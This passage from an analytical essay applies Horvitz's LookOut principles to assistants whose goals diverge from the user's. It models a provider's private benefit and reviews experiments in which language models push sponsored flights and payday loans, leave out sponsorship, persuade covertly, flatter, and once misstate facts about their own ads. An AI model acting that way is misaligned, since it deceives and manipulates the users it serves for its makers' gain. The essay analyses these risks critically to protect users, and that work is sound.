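The threshold varies with circumstances, as three cases from Horvitz show, though the figures here are not his. An unwanted calendar does more harm to a user who is absorbed in other work. If that lowers u(A,¬G) from 0.2 to 0, the loss rises to 0.8 and the threshold to about 0.57. On a large screen, the calendar may not cover what the user is reading. If u(A,¬G) is then 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.33. A user in a hurry suffers more when help fails to appear. If that lowers u(¬A,G) from 0.4 to 0.1, the gain from acting rises to 0.9 and the threshold falls to 0.4.

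### Adding a private benefit

All four utilities so far are the user's. Suppose LookOut's makers earn something every time the calendar opens, as in the imaginary bonus scheme, and the program counts these earnings as an amount b, in the same units as the user's utilities. Horvitz's model has no such term, and the following extension is only an illustration.

The makers earn b whether or not the user wanted the calendar, so b raises the value of acting in both columns. LookOut now acts when p × g + b is greater than (1 − p) × l, which gives a new threshold:

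(l − b) / (l + g)

When b is 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25. When b is 0.6 or more, the threshold is zero or below, so LookOut opens the calendar over every message.

How much does this cost the user? At b = 0.3, the extra calendars appear over messages with probabilities between 0.25 and 0.5. Close to 0.5 the user loses almost nothing on average, because the chance of a welcome calendar nearly makes up for the chance of an unwelcome one. At 0.25 the user's expected loss is 0.3, the same as b. The average loss on these messages is thus half of b. If probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share b/(l + g) of all messages falls in this range. Multiplying the two gives the user's average loss per message, as long as b is no larger than l:

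b² / (2(l + g))

For comparison, an honest LookOut raises the user's average utility by 0.15 over having no assistant, from 0.60 to 0.75.

| Private benefit b | Threshold | User's average loss | What LookOut still adds for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.146 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 0.1125 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Because b is squared, the user's loss is small when the divergence is slight but grows quickly as it widens. The first calendars that a biased program adds are ones the user barely minds. At b = 0.3, the user has lost a quarter of LookOut's potential benefit but is still better off with it, and may have no complaint. At b = 0.6, LookOut is worth nothing to the user.

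This result depends on the even spread of probabilities, and real inboxes probably look different. In an inbox where nine in ten messages have a 5% chance of needing the calendar and the tenth has a 90% chance, a private benefit of 0.3 changes nothing, because no message has a probability between the two thresholds. With a benefit of 0.6, LookOut opens the calendar for every message, and the user loses on average about ten times what they would have gained from an unbiased LookOut. So a classifier that separates messages sharply gives some protection against a mild bias of this kind, but none against a strong one.

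### One threshold, two explanations

Suppose an outsider watches LookOut long enough to work out that it acts above 0.25. The biased program has this threshold because it puts the user's loss at 0.6 and adds 0.3 for its makers. An unbiased program would have the same threshold if its designers put the harm to the user from an unwanted calendar at only 0.2, since 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) is also 0.25. The two programs would open the calendar for the same messages.

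To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to read the values inside the program or change the private benefit while everything about the user stays the same. More observation of the same kind won't help. If calendars appeared more often in the months when Microsoft paid a bonus, the honest explanation would be hard to maintain. Users can't run this test because they don't know when, or whether, anyone is paying. Researchers can, and the experiments on sponsored recommendations described below work this way.

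### Where the numbers come from

Users could either replace LookOut's default utilities with their own or directly set the two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. If the program and the user share goals, the choice is a matter of convenience, but if their goals diverge, setting the thresholds protects the user better. A user who enters four utilities cannot know whether the program adds a fifth number for a private benefit before it decides. If the user fixes the threshold at 0.5, that benefit can influence the decision only through the probability. To reach the threshold for a message whose real chance was 25%, the program would have to report 50%.

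A user can at least check for that kind of cheating. If LookOut's ratings are accurate, the user should have wanted the calendar for about half of the messages it rates at about 50%. The check needs honest records of what the user wanted, which are hard to get once the program's prompts have influenced them, and few users would probably bother.

Setting values by hand also stops being practical when an assistant can do a great many things. Nobody will enter four utilities for renting a suit and four more for fixing a bug. Shaikh and colleagues regard the lack of such numbers as a major obstacle to using Horvitz's rule in practice, and in Gumbo they had a language model estimate them. Each time Gumbo forms a new statement about the user, it generates five suggestions. For each suggestion, the language model estimates the probability P that the user would find it of some value, the benefit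 B of carrying it out, the cost C_FP of interrupting for nothing (a false positive) and the cost C_FN of keeping quiet about something useful (a false negative). Gumbo then compares:

- interrupting: P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP
- not interrupting: −P × C_FN

Interrupting is the better choice when P is greater than C_FP/(C_FP + B + C_FN). This is Horvitz's threshold again, with C_FP as the loss and B + C_FN as the gain. If the model estimated B at 5, C_FN at 3 and C_FP at 4, Gumbo would interrupt whenever P was above a third.

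In practice, too many suggestions still passed the test. Shaikh and colleagues explain that Horvitz's framework treats each action as independent, whereas the tenth suggestion in a minute is much less welcome than the first. They therefore added a fixed limit of one suggestion a minute. The formula may also have contributed. If the model counts a suggestion's missed benefit as the cost of not making it, the same benefit appears in both B and C_FN, and the threshold comes out too low.

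Another weakness of the benefit estimates is that they seem to have assumed Gumbo's help would succeed. Participants judged 20.69% of its suggestions to be on the right track but badly executed. Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders so that he could discreetly follow a basketball game at work, but it had no access to the computer's notifications. It also offered help with things that people were about to finish or had already done.

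These are errors, and nothing suggests that Gumbo was designed to mislead users. But the method shows how easily someone could introduce a private benefit. Doing so in LookOut would have required changing a number. In an assistant like Gumbo, the values come from a prompt that the developer writes, so adding a sentence about the merits of a partner's shop, for example, could raise B for every suggestion that involves the shop. The increase would remain even if the user corrected every statement in the user model.

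### Providers with something to gain

Some researchers explicitly include the provider's benefit in the objective. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) has the platform maximise the sum of the advertisers' value and the user's satisfaction. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) combines the platform's revenue with the user's utility, so that heavy promotion becomes more expensive when it lowers the quality of the answer. In its experiments, the platform earned significantly more than under standard auction pricing.

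Both designs take the user's interests into account and would hold back a crude sales pitch. Maximising the sum also has some economic merit. In the illustration with b at 0.3, the makers earn an extra 0.075 per message on average while the user loses 0.0375, so the two together are better off. But Horvitz's rule stops the system where the user would start to lose, while a rule that maximises the sum stops it only where the user's loss would exceed the makers' gain.

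The largest commercial case so far is ChatGPT. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would show ads to adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026), OpenAI promised to label the ads and place them below the answers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not accept money to influence what ChatGPT tells people. Altman had earlier called selling a place in the ranking "catastrophic", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*.

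If OpenAI keeps this promise, advertisers' payments will not affect which products ChatGPT recommends. The promise covers only ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI can still change the rest of the advertising programme. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) describes as a "wide open hole" the clause in which OpenAI reserves the right to add "formats, objectives and buying models". On 5 October 2026, OpenAI introduced a visual ad format and more tools for measuring an ad's effect. Its announcement, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that the new ads appear while ChatGPT is processing a request.

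Even with the answers kept separate from the ads, OpenAI gains from each conversation in which it can show one. It could therefore benefit from prolonging a conversation or steering it towards subjects that advertisers pay for, though there is no sign in these reports that it has done either. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* quotes a former OpenAI researcher, who resigned over the advertising, warning that ads built on what people confide to ChatGPT could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent." The same article shows why asking the assistant is no substitute for inspection. A reporter asked ChatGPT why no ads had appeared and got an answer, complete with a chart, that they ran only on mobile phones, which OpenAI then said was untrue.

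### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour certain airlines that paid the booking company a commission. When a traveller asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random for each trial, so a mistaken idea of what travellers like can't explain the pattern.

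In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues measured something close to b. They varied the traveller's wealth, from $400 to $200,000, and the commission, from 1% to 20% of the fare. For each model they then estimated three quantities:

- a basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight;
- a weight on the traveller's utility, in which the fare counts as a share of the traveller's wealth;
- a weight on the company's utility, which rises with the commission in dollars.

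Most models had a moderate to high basic tendency. They adjusted fairly reliably to the traveller's wealth, but much less reliably to the size of the commission. In the illustration, b was more like a flat bonus that the instruction switched on than a share of the profits. The commission result calls for some caution, because a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time has little room to respond to a bigger commission. *Just Ask for a Table* later repeated the work and came within four percentage points of the original basic tendency for GPT-3.5.

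Another test is closer to LookOut because the assistant does something nobody requested. The traveller named the flight to book, and the model knew of a sponsored alternative. Every model brought up the alternative at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every trial. None of the models misstated the facts about either flight, but on average they left out the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

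Wu and colleagues also had a person in serious financial trouble ask for advice. The model was instructed to promote payday lenders, whose short-term loans are notoriously expensive, when doing so was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders in at least 60% of their replies, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1%. The condition was nearly the same as the one in Horvitz's rule, that acting should have greater expected value "for the user". Including it in the instructions evidently did not provide the values needed to apply it.

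A well-meaning company also cannot count on setting the values by instruction. When Wu and colleagues told the flight assistants to act only in the customer's interest, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often at rates above 90%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For example, GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the company's option in the customer-service experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

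No real travellers took part in any of this, so it shows what assistants recommend but not whether people follow the recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular ebook readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. They marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored and assigned each reader to one of five versions of the shop. The chat versions used five leading models. Detection in the table is the share of the titles a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored, counted as zero for readers who noticed no bias.

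| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chance alone would give 20%. Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect, but telling the chatbot to sell had a very large one. The labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers saw that a book was sponsored but didn't connect this with how the chatbot argued. Much of its arguing consisted of underselling the other books. Conversations in which the model hedged about those books, or described them flatly, were the most likely to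 end with the person choosing a sponsored book.

It is less clear that the readers were worse off. Afterwards they could keep the book or take a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points in the three persuasion versions and barely changed in the search version. The sponsored titles were random picks from books that already matched the reader's request, so the second-best choice was probably nearly as good as the best. In the illustration, this is the region where a private benefit does the user little harm. A sponsored loan or medical treatment could be far outside it, and Salvi and colleagues don't claim that their results apply to such purchases.

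### Value over doing it by hand

Principle 1's call for "genuine value" can be read as advice against building useless gadgets. It is also a second comparison of utilities, made once for the whole service instead of for each message. Like the first comparison, it depends on who supplies the figures.

Any user could measure much of LookOut's costs and benefits by counting the steps it saves and checking whether the appointment is on the right day.

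The value of advice is harder for its recipient to judge. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. A provider that measured value by satisfaction would have concluded that the persuading chatbot was an improvement. Competition for customers will not necessarily correct this. Wu and colleagues point out that a platform often has to give its users a good experience to survive, which should limit the private benefit. That limit works only for losses that users notice, and fewer than one in four readers who used a persuading chatbot without labels noticed any bias.

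Even an honest estimate of value can miss what a particular person gets out of a task. Gumbo had recorded that one participant liked planning trips, so it offered a few ideas for the honeymoon and left the planning to the participant. Another participant had put off listening to a podcast that an adviser had recommended. Gumbo's attempt to relate the podcast to the participant's research was "total garbage", but it prompted the participant to listen and then work on the subject for hours. The participant almost preferred this to a finished product.

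Advertising complicates the weighing of costs and benefits in the provider's favour. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbots that sell both subscriptions and advertising, concedes that a sponsored comparison may suit the user less well, but argues that the revenue can make it worthwhile to serve people who would otherwise get no useful service. In the illustration, a LookOut with b at 0.3 is clearly better for such people than none. This is a serious argument against banning advertisements outright, but it supports only advertisements that leave the user better off on balance, and the provider is badly placed to certify that they do. Wu and colleagues expect that assistants with advertising will often be substantially less useful than the same assistants without it.

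The comparison also depends on how well the user can do without the assistant. LookOut ran on top of Outlook and left every menu in place, so a user who disliked it lost nothing by ignoring it. A provider that controls both the assistant and the ordinary interface can make the assistant look more valuable by letting the interface get worse. If the calendar button moves into a submenu, u(¬A,G) might drop from 0.4 to 0.1. The gain from LookOut's help then rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and its threshold falls to 0.4, just as for a user in a hurry. Under a literal reading of both principles, the automation should now act more often, even though the user is worse off than before.

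Providers can also make refusing less attractive. Search Engine Journal reports that users of ChatGPT's free plan can turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. Users still have a clearly stated choice, but as the alternative gets worse, their continued use of the service becomes weaker evidence of its quality.

### Verdicts on principles 4 and 1

Principle 4, which calls for weighing costs and benefits under uncertainty, protects the user only if those costs and benefits are the user's. A system with a private benefit from opening the calendar can follow the procedure perfectly and open it for every message. LookOut also lets users set the threshold themselves, which goes further than the principle requires. This option would protect users where the system has few enough actions for them to set the thresholds, and where they can check the reported probabilities against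 a record of what they wanted.

Principle 1 protects the user on two conditions. Doing the task by hand must remain possible and no harder than it was before the automation was added, and the user, or someone independent of the provider, must judge which way is better. The user can test the first condition by switching the assistant off for a week and doing the same work without it. The second is easy to meet for appointments but hard for recommendations, because the user may need to see the options the assistant passed over to judge how much it helped.

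## Choosing when to approach the user, what to ask and in what manner

When LookOut's calculation favours offering help, the program still has to choose a moment, decide whether to ask first, and behave acceptably while the user considers the offer. Principles 3, 5 and 10 cover these choices, which matter a good deal if the system's goal may differ from the user's, because an offer lets the user notice and refuse something they don't want.

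### How long LookOut waits

Few people want a calendar to cover a long message right after they open it. To find out how long LookOut should wait, Horvitz and his team had it measure the time between several users opening a message and manually starting the scheduling service. They took this interval as the time a user prefers to spend on a message before accepting help.

The interval grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, rising slowly for short messages, steeply for medium ones and slowly again for long ones. Horvitz's plot of one user's data covers messages of up to 2,500 bytes, roughly 400 words, and waits of up to ten seconds. He does not explain the shape. Perhaps even a one-line message takes a moment to absorb, and people stop reading a long one closely once they have found the date.

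A designer can build the curve into the utilities, so that opening an unneeded calendar after two seconds counts as worse than opening it after eight. Alternatively, LookOut can decide whether to help in the same way as before, then delay the offer until the curve predicts that the user is ready. The program comes with a default curve but can also fit a personal one to the user's record. Users can instead set a fixed delay.

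The model accounts only for reading time. It can't detect that the user's phone is ringing, and Horvitz was still studying whether vague or complicated dates make people wait longer. Still, the curve reflects a real pattern, and an assistant that uses it will be less annoying than one that doesn't.

### Other uses for a timing model

An estimate of when a user will be ready also roughly indicates how much the user will have read by then. Suppose a long message proposes a meeting in its first line and cancels it in its last, and the curve predicts that the user needs eight seconds. The real LookOut waits eight seconds, by which time the user knows the meeting is off and declines. A version whose makers earn money for every saved appointment might do better to ask after three seconds, if enough people agree to a plausible offer before reading on, and it could use the same curve to pick that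 moment.

Interrupting someone can also do little harm for different reasons. Someone who has just finished a task has attention to spare and can examine an offer properly, while someone clearing their inbox mechanically at the end of a long day has no train of thought to lose but probably won't examine anything. A model that predicts only how disruptive an interruption will be could give both moments the same score. This is a small flaw in an honest assistant, but an assistant that benefits from careless agreement would gain more by approaching the tired user.

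Hurry creates a similar ambiguity. Under Horvitz's rule the system should act more readily for a user in a hurry, since missing help costs that user more. Such a user also has the least time to check the result. An outsider who saw an assistant acting more boldly on hurried people could not tell whether it was being considerate or taking advantage. (This follows from how the model works. Measuring the effect would take an experiment that varied the moment of an offer and counted how many bad offers people caught.)

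One remedy is to let the user decide in advance when the AI should step in. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tested this with 66 people who solved sliding-car puzzles. Each puzzle began with a budget of $3, which shrank by a cent a second and by more when the AI helped. In one mode, participants pressed a button for help. In the other, they chose beforehand how long they had to be idle (ten seconds, for example) before the AI made a set number of moves. Any action by the participant reset the timer.

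Participants performed about equally well in both modes but had a better opinion of the AI in the timer mode, even when they had little money left at the end. People evidently don't mind unrequested help, at least when they have set the conditions for it. The same search program found the shortest solution in both modes, so participants' better opinion came from how the help arrived rather than from the AI's competence. But a puzzle helper has nothing to gain from moving a car, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to timed help from an assistant that is trying to sell them something.

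### Asking as a third option

In the running example, LookOut could only open the calendar or do nothing. Horvitz adds the option of asking the user, which has two utilities: u(D,G) if the user wants the calendar and u(D,¬G) if the user doesn't (D stands for dialog). Let these be 0.85 and 0.7. Asking a user who wants the calendar is slightly worse than opening it straight away, which scores 1. Asking a user who doesn't want it is a little worse than doing nothing, which scores 0.8, but much better than opening the calendar, which scores 0.2.

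The expected utility of asking is p × 0.85 + (1 − p) × 0.7. Comparing it with the other two options gives two thresholds:

- asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 0.18
- opening the calendar is better than asking when p is above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or 0.77

LookOut therefore asks whenever the probability lies between 0.18 and 0.77. If probabilities are spread evenly, asking raises the user's average utility from 0.75 to 0.80.

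Suppose the makers earn a private benefit of 0.3 whenever the calendar opens, so that asking earns it only if the user agrees. The lower threshold drops to 0.1/0.85, or 0.12, and the upper one to 0.2/0.35, or 0.57. Compared with a program that counted only the user's interests, this one asks about unlikely goals it would otherwise leave alone, and opens the calendar in some cases where it would otherwise ask first. Between 0.12 and 0.18, its question works mainly as a sales offer. If the private benefit rises above about 0.48, the program never asks, because it always calculates a higher value for either opening the calendar or doing nothing.

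The program's option to ask still protects the user to some extent. With an even spread and a private benefit of 0.3, the user loses about 0.014 per message on average, compared with 0.0375 when the program cannot ask. Once the program has asked, the calendar stays closed unless the user says yes. This protection works only if the program obeys the answer and the user means it.

### Choosing the question

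LookOut had very few questions to choose from, such as whether the user wanted to see the calendar. A language model can ask anything, so it also has to work out which question is worth the user's time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from Horvitz's principles 2 and 5 and treats this as a value-of-information problem. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best result the assistant can produce after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best result it can produce now.

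Someone might ask an assistant for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is more useful.

To train a model to find such questions, Pranav M R and colleagues split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details. They hid up to 15 of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. When the models could ask one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. Both recovered about 14% without asking anything, so training improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.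 In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped users get closer to a target picture with fewer questions and less time.

When the trained models could decide when to stop, they usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. In Li and colleagues' test of assistants' memory, assistants also tended to ask too little and rely on assumptions, even when told that a user preferred to supply missing information step by step or in a structured form. These models more often go ahead without checking, unlike the agents Horvitz complained about, which bothered people too much. A user therefore can't infer much from how seldom an assistant asks, because both ordinary training and a private benefit can lead it to ask less.

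The definition of a question's value uses the user's utility, so it again assumes that the program shares the user's goals. If LookOut puts the odds for a message at exactly even, and we ignore the small bother of the question, a truthful answer raises the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.9 and is therefore worth 0.3 to an honest program. If the program gets a private benefit of 0.3 from opening the calendar, the answer is worth only 0.15 to it. If the benefit is 0.6, the answer is worth nothing, because the program does as well by opening the calendar whatever the user says. An assistant with its own aim will look for answers that affect that aim. A seller of retraining courses, for example, learns more from "How much have you saved?" than from "Do you enjoy your work?"

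An assistant that asks a question also chooses what the question is about. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) objects that mixed-initiative systems manage who should act and when, but take the task as already defined. LookOut can ask whether to schedule a meeting, but it can't suggest an email instead. The paper calls for assistants that raise possibilities their users have not thought of, within limits on how strongly they intervene. It borrows these limits from research on initiative at work, which encourages initiative where mistakes are correctable and warns that overreach causes conflict even when intentions are good. Such an assistant would be more useful than LookOut if it shared the user's goal. It would also have far more influence over what the user considers, and if it had a reason to leave out a possibility, the user would find the omission hard to notice.

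### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic has published figures on how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, which can edit files and run commands for many minutes at a stretch. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by The Greek Courier, new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A summary relayed by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, says new users let the agent carry out every action without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's explanation that beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

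According to the summary from CFA UK, when the work is most complex, the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as humans interrupt it. The summary describes these stops as an important form of oversight. That is reasonable if the worry is error, because an agent that is unsure which of two databases to change should ask. But these stops cover only the doubts that the agent raises. If its goal diverged from the user's, it would have the least reason to ask about the step where a question was most needed.

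People also seem to check less as the work gets harder. The Decoder reports that among developers using Anthropic's models through its API, some form of human oversight covers 87% of actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The figures come from Anthropic, which makes the agent, and counting questions doesn't show which were necessary. But the figures suggest that on difficult work users already depend heavily on the agent to judge when to consult them.

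### Answers people give to end the conversation

The thresholds for asking are based on the assumption that only users who want the calendar say yes, but some people accept offers they don't need. Suppose a quarter of the users who don't want the calendar say yes anyway, and that having to deal with both the question and the window gives them a utility of 0.1. The average utility of asking users who don't want the calendar then falls from 0.7 to 0.55, which changes all the thresholds.

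| | Starts asking at | Opens without asking at |
|---|---|---|
| No private benefit, every yes sincere | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Private benefit 0.3, every yes sincere | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| No private benefit, a quarter give in | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Private benefit 0.3, a quarter give in | 0.19 | 0.45 |

An honest program that accounts for this habit is much less likely to ask about unlikely goals, because the answer no longer protects the user as well. The biased program is less deterred because it also benefits from an insincere yes. When the probability that the user has the goal is between 0.19 and 0.36, only the biased program asks.

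A program can also ask again after the user says no. If each needless question has a one in four chance of getting the user to give in, four questions in a row will get a yes 68% of the time. Under Principle 5, designers should consider the burden of bothering the user, and a designer who weighs that burden honestly will stop well before the fourth question. Nothing else in the principle limits how often a system may ask.

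### What a biased listener can learn

Assistants often need to ask how long, how much or how soon, and a user who suspects the assistant's motives may not want to answer exactly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much such an answer can convey. An informed party sends a message to another, who then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the informed party reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the message becomes more informative as the parties' preferences become more alike.

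Here the user is the informed party and the assistant is the listener. Suppose an assistant books meetings of up to an hour and asks how long the user would like. The assistant's maker earns more from longer meetings, so the assistant aims for six minutes more than the user wants, or 0.1 on a scale where an hour is 1. The user's preferred length is equally likely to be anything up to an hour, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the length it aims for and the length booked.

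If the user truthfully says "30 minutes" and the assistant believes it, the assistant books 36, so the user would do better to say 24. But an assistant that expects this will add the six minutes back. The user then has to say an even lower number, and the assistant can no longer learn anything from exact figures.

Coarser statements survive. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides on game theory, derives how many distinct messages are possible. With a difference of a between the two sides, n messages can work only if

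1/n + 2a(1 − n) > 0

For a = 0.1, the left side is 0.3 with two messages and about −0.07 with three, so the user can send at most two messages with different meanings. The assistant books 27 minutes if the message means "less than 42 minutes" and 57 if it means "more than 42 minutes". The dividing line is 42 because a user who wants exactly that is 15 minutes away from either booking. A user who wants ten minutes gets 27. If a were 0.01, seven messages would be possible, and at 0.25 or more the user can't usefully say anything.

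LookOut's question is different because it involves only two possible user goals and two possible actions. After a sincere no, leaving the calendar closed is worth 0.8 to the program, and opening it is worth 0.2 plus the private benefit. If that benefit is below 0.6, the program does better by obeying, so the user has no reason to lie. Above 0.6, the program opens the calendar whatever the user says, so the answer is useless. A yes or no therefore stays fully informative until the bias reaches this threshold, whereas even a slight bias makes a graded answer less precise. A user who distrusts an assistant would thus do better to answer definite proposals ("Thursday at three, for half an hour?") than to state limits or preferences on a scale.

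In this model both sides know about the bias, but most users of an assistant do not. A trusting user says "30 minutes", gets 36, and may never find out why. Even people who know about a conflict of interest tend to say too much. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory experiments in which people revealed less as their interests moved apart, as the theory predicts, but still more than it predicts. People are probably no more guarded with an assistant that seems friendly.

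### The courteous butler

Horvitz wanted LookOut to make its offers like a good butler. If LookOut is confident, then before showing a calendar view or tentative appointment, the animated character announces that it has prepared one. If the character asks a question and the user says "hmmm" or "uh", it stays longer because the user seems to be thinking, and it makes an apologetic gesture only if the user doesn't answer.

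All of this is sensible design for a program that serves the user. Waiting through a "hmmm" gives a slow speaker time to answer. The same cue would also help a salesman decide to spend more time on a hesitant customer.

The user learns nothing from the apology in particular about whose interests the program serves, and the theory of signalling explains why. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the conditions under which a signal conveys hidden information. A warranty can show that goods are sound because honouring it costs a maker of poor goods more. A telephone message from an old friend costs nothing to leave, whether the friend wants to discuss old times or ask a favour. If a message is free and every kind of sender would like the same response to it, the listener learns nothing from it.

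An honest LookOut and one that earns a bonus would both benefit if the user kept them installed, and neither would lose anything by making an apologetic gesture, so the user should expect the gesture from both.

A program that earns a bonus for opening the calendar gives up a chance to do so when it leaves the screen. If it withdraws when it could have pressed on, the user has some evidence that it shares their goals. The evidence is weak, because a program that is likely to stay installed for a year can miss one chance today and still earn bonuses later.

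Providers could send more convincing signals, such as a promise to refund the cost of any booking the user did not want. Like the warranty, this promise would be cheap for a provider whose assistant rarely makes such bookings and expensive for one whose assistant makes many. Polite wording does not separate providers in this way, since a language model can produce any amount of it.

Designers also can't settle on one set of manners for everybody. Li and colleagues based their four simulated users on characters from American television comedies and recorded how each would like an assistant to behave, at work and in private. In 18 of 56 cases, the same character preferred different behaviour in the two settings. One character had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All the memory systems had stored the objection, but three of the four failed to retrieve it, and the assistant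 chose to keep sending many unprompted messages. This looked inconsiderate but involved no ill will, so bad manners too are weak evidence of an assistant's intentions.

### Agreement and trust

Assistants can also show courtesy by agreeing with users, but this does more harm than a needless apology because users rely on what the assistant agrees to. Training on people's ratings tends to make language models sycophantic, so they affirm what the user already thinks.

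Suppose half of a user's plans are sound, and a frank adviser approves 90% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones. Its approval then raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50% to 82%. A flatterer that approved 95% of the sound plans and 90% of the unsound ones would give the user more encouragement, but its approval would raise the chance only to 51%. In Sobel's terms, the flatterer comes close to pooling, where every type of sender sends the same signal and the receiver learns nothing from it.

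Flattery of this kind can happen without anyone intending it. It becomes more serious when the assistant also has something to gain, because its approval can then depend on who profits from the plan. If the assistant already praises every idea, the user may not notice when it praises one because it is sponsored.

People would be safer if they trusted such assistants less, but experiments with human participants suggest that how much people like an assistant is only loosely related to how well it serves them. The puzzle players thought more highly of timed help than of help on request, though it was no better. In two experiments described earlier, ebook readers were more satisfied with chatbots, including those told to sell, and people still found advisers with hidden objectives helpful. These experiments varied how help was delivered, whether the chatbot was told to sell and whether the adviser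 had a hidden objective. They didn't test flattery separately, so they can't establish how much trust it alone would add. But they show that a provider can't treat users' warm opinion of an assistant as proof that it serves their interests.

A cold or argumentative manner is no better evidence of honesty, since a dishonest assistant could imitate that too. A record of disagreement that the user can check helps more, such as an assistant having advised against a purchase that would have earned its provider money. Such advice is a costly signal in Sobel's sense, although a provider could deliberately lose a few small sales to win a large one.

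### Verdicts on principles 3, 5 and 10

Principle 3, on attention and timing, depends on the shared-goal assumption. A model of the user's attention helps a system find a considerate moment only if the system uses it for that purpose. Users are better protected when they set the timing themselves, as with LookOut's fixed delay or the idle timer in the puzzles, because they can measure a delay but can't check whether the assistant chose a moment for their benefit.

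Asking the user, as Principle 5 recommends, protects them if nothing happens without a yes, if they have the time and information to consider the answer, and if the system can't keep asking until they give in. The user can test part of this by refusing a series of offers and then checking the calendar. The principle also lets the system decide when to ask, and much of the harm from the private benefit arises there, because it increases the number of actions the system takes without asking. To prevent this, the user or somebody independent of the provider has to specify which actions always require a question, and software outside the assistant has to block those actions until the user agrees.

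Principle 10, on socially appropriate behaviour, depends on the shared-goal assumption, and of the three principles it protects users least when goals diverge. Horvitz asked for the manners of a benevolent assistant, which make such an assistant more pleasant to work with. An assistant that isn't benevolent can have the same manners, and users are then less likely to look closely at it.

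## Letting the user start and stop the system

Even an assistant with good timing and manners will sometimes offer help the user doesn't want, or fail to offer help they do. Under Principle 6, designers should therefore give the user quick, direct ways to start and end the service. Horvitz attributes these mistakes to the system's uncertainty. The controls are harder to make effective if the system's goal differs from the user's, because they then have to work on a system that benefits from continuing.

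### Who carries out the instruction

When the user clicks the LookOut icon, the program analyses the message on the screen and opens a menu for scheduling an appointment, organising a meeting, or scheduling from copied text. In manual mode, this is the only way to start the service. In the automated modes, the user can click the icon when LookOut fails to offer help automatically.

Saying "go away" to LookOut's animated character is a request, so it works only if the program complies. If the program shares the user's goal, the only risk is that it will misrecognise the words, which better speech recognition will make less likely. But a program that benefits from keeping the character on the screen could leave it there even after recognising the words perfectly.

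Sorting the controls by what carries them out shows which are requests and which are external.

| What the user does | What carries it out |
|---|---|
| Says "go away" | LookOut |
| Switches LookOut to manual mode | LookOut |
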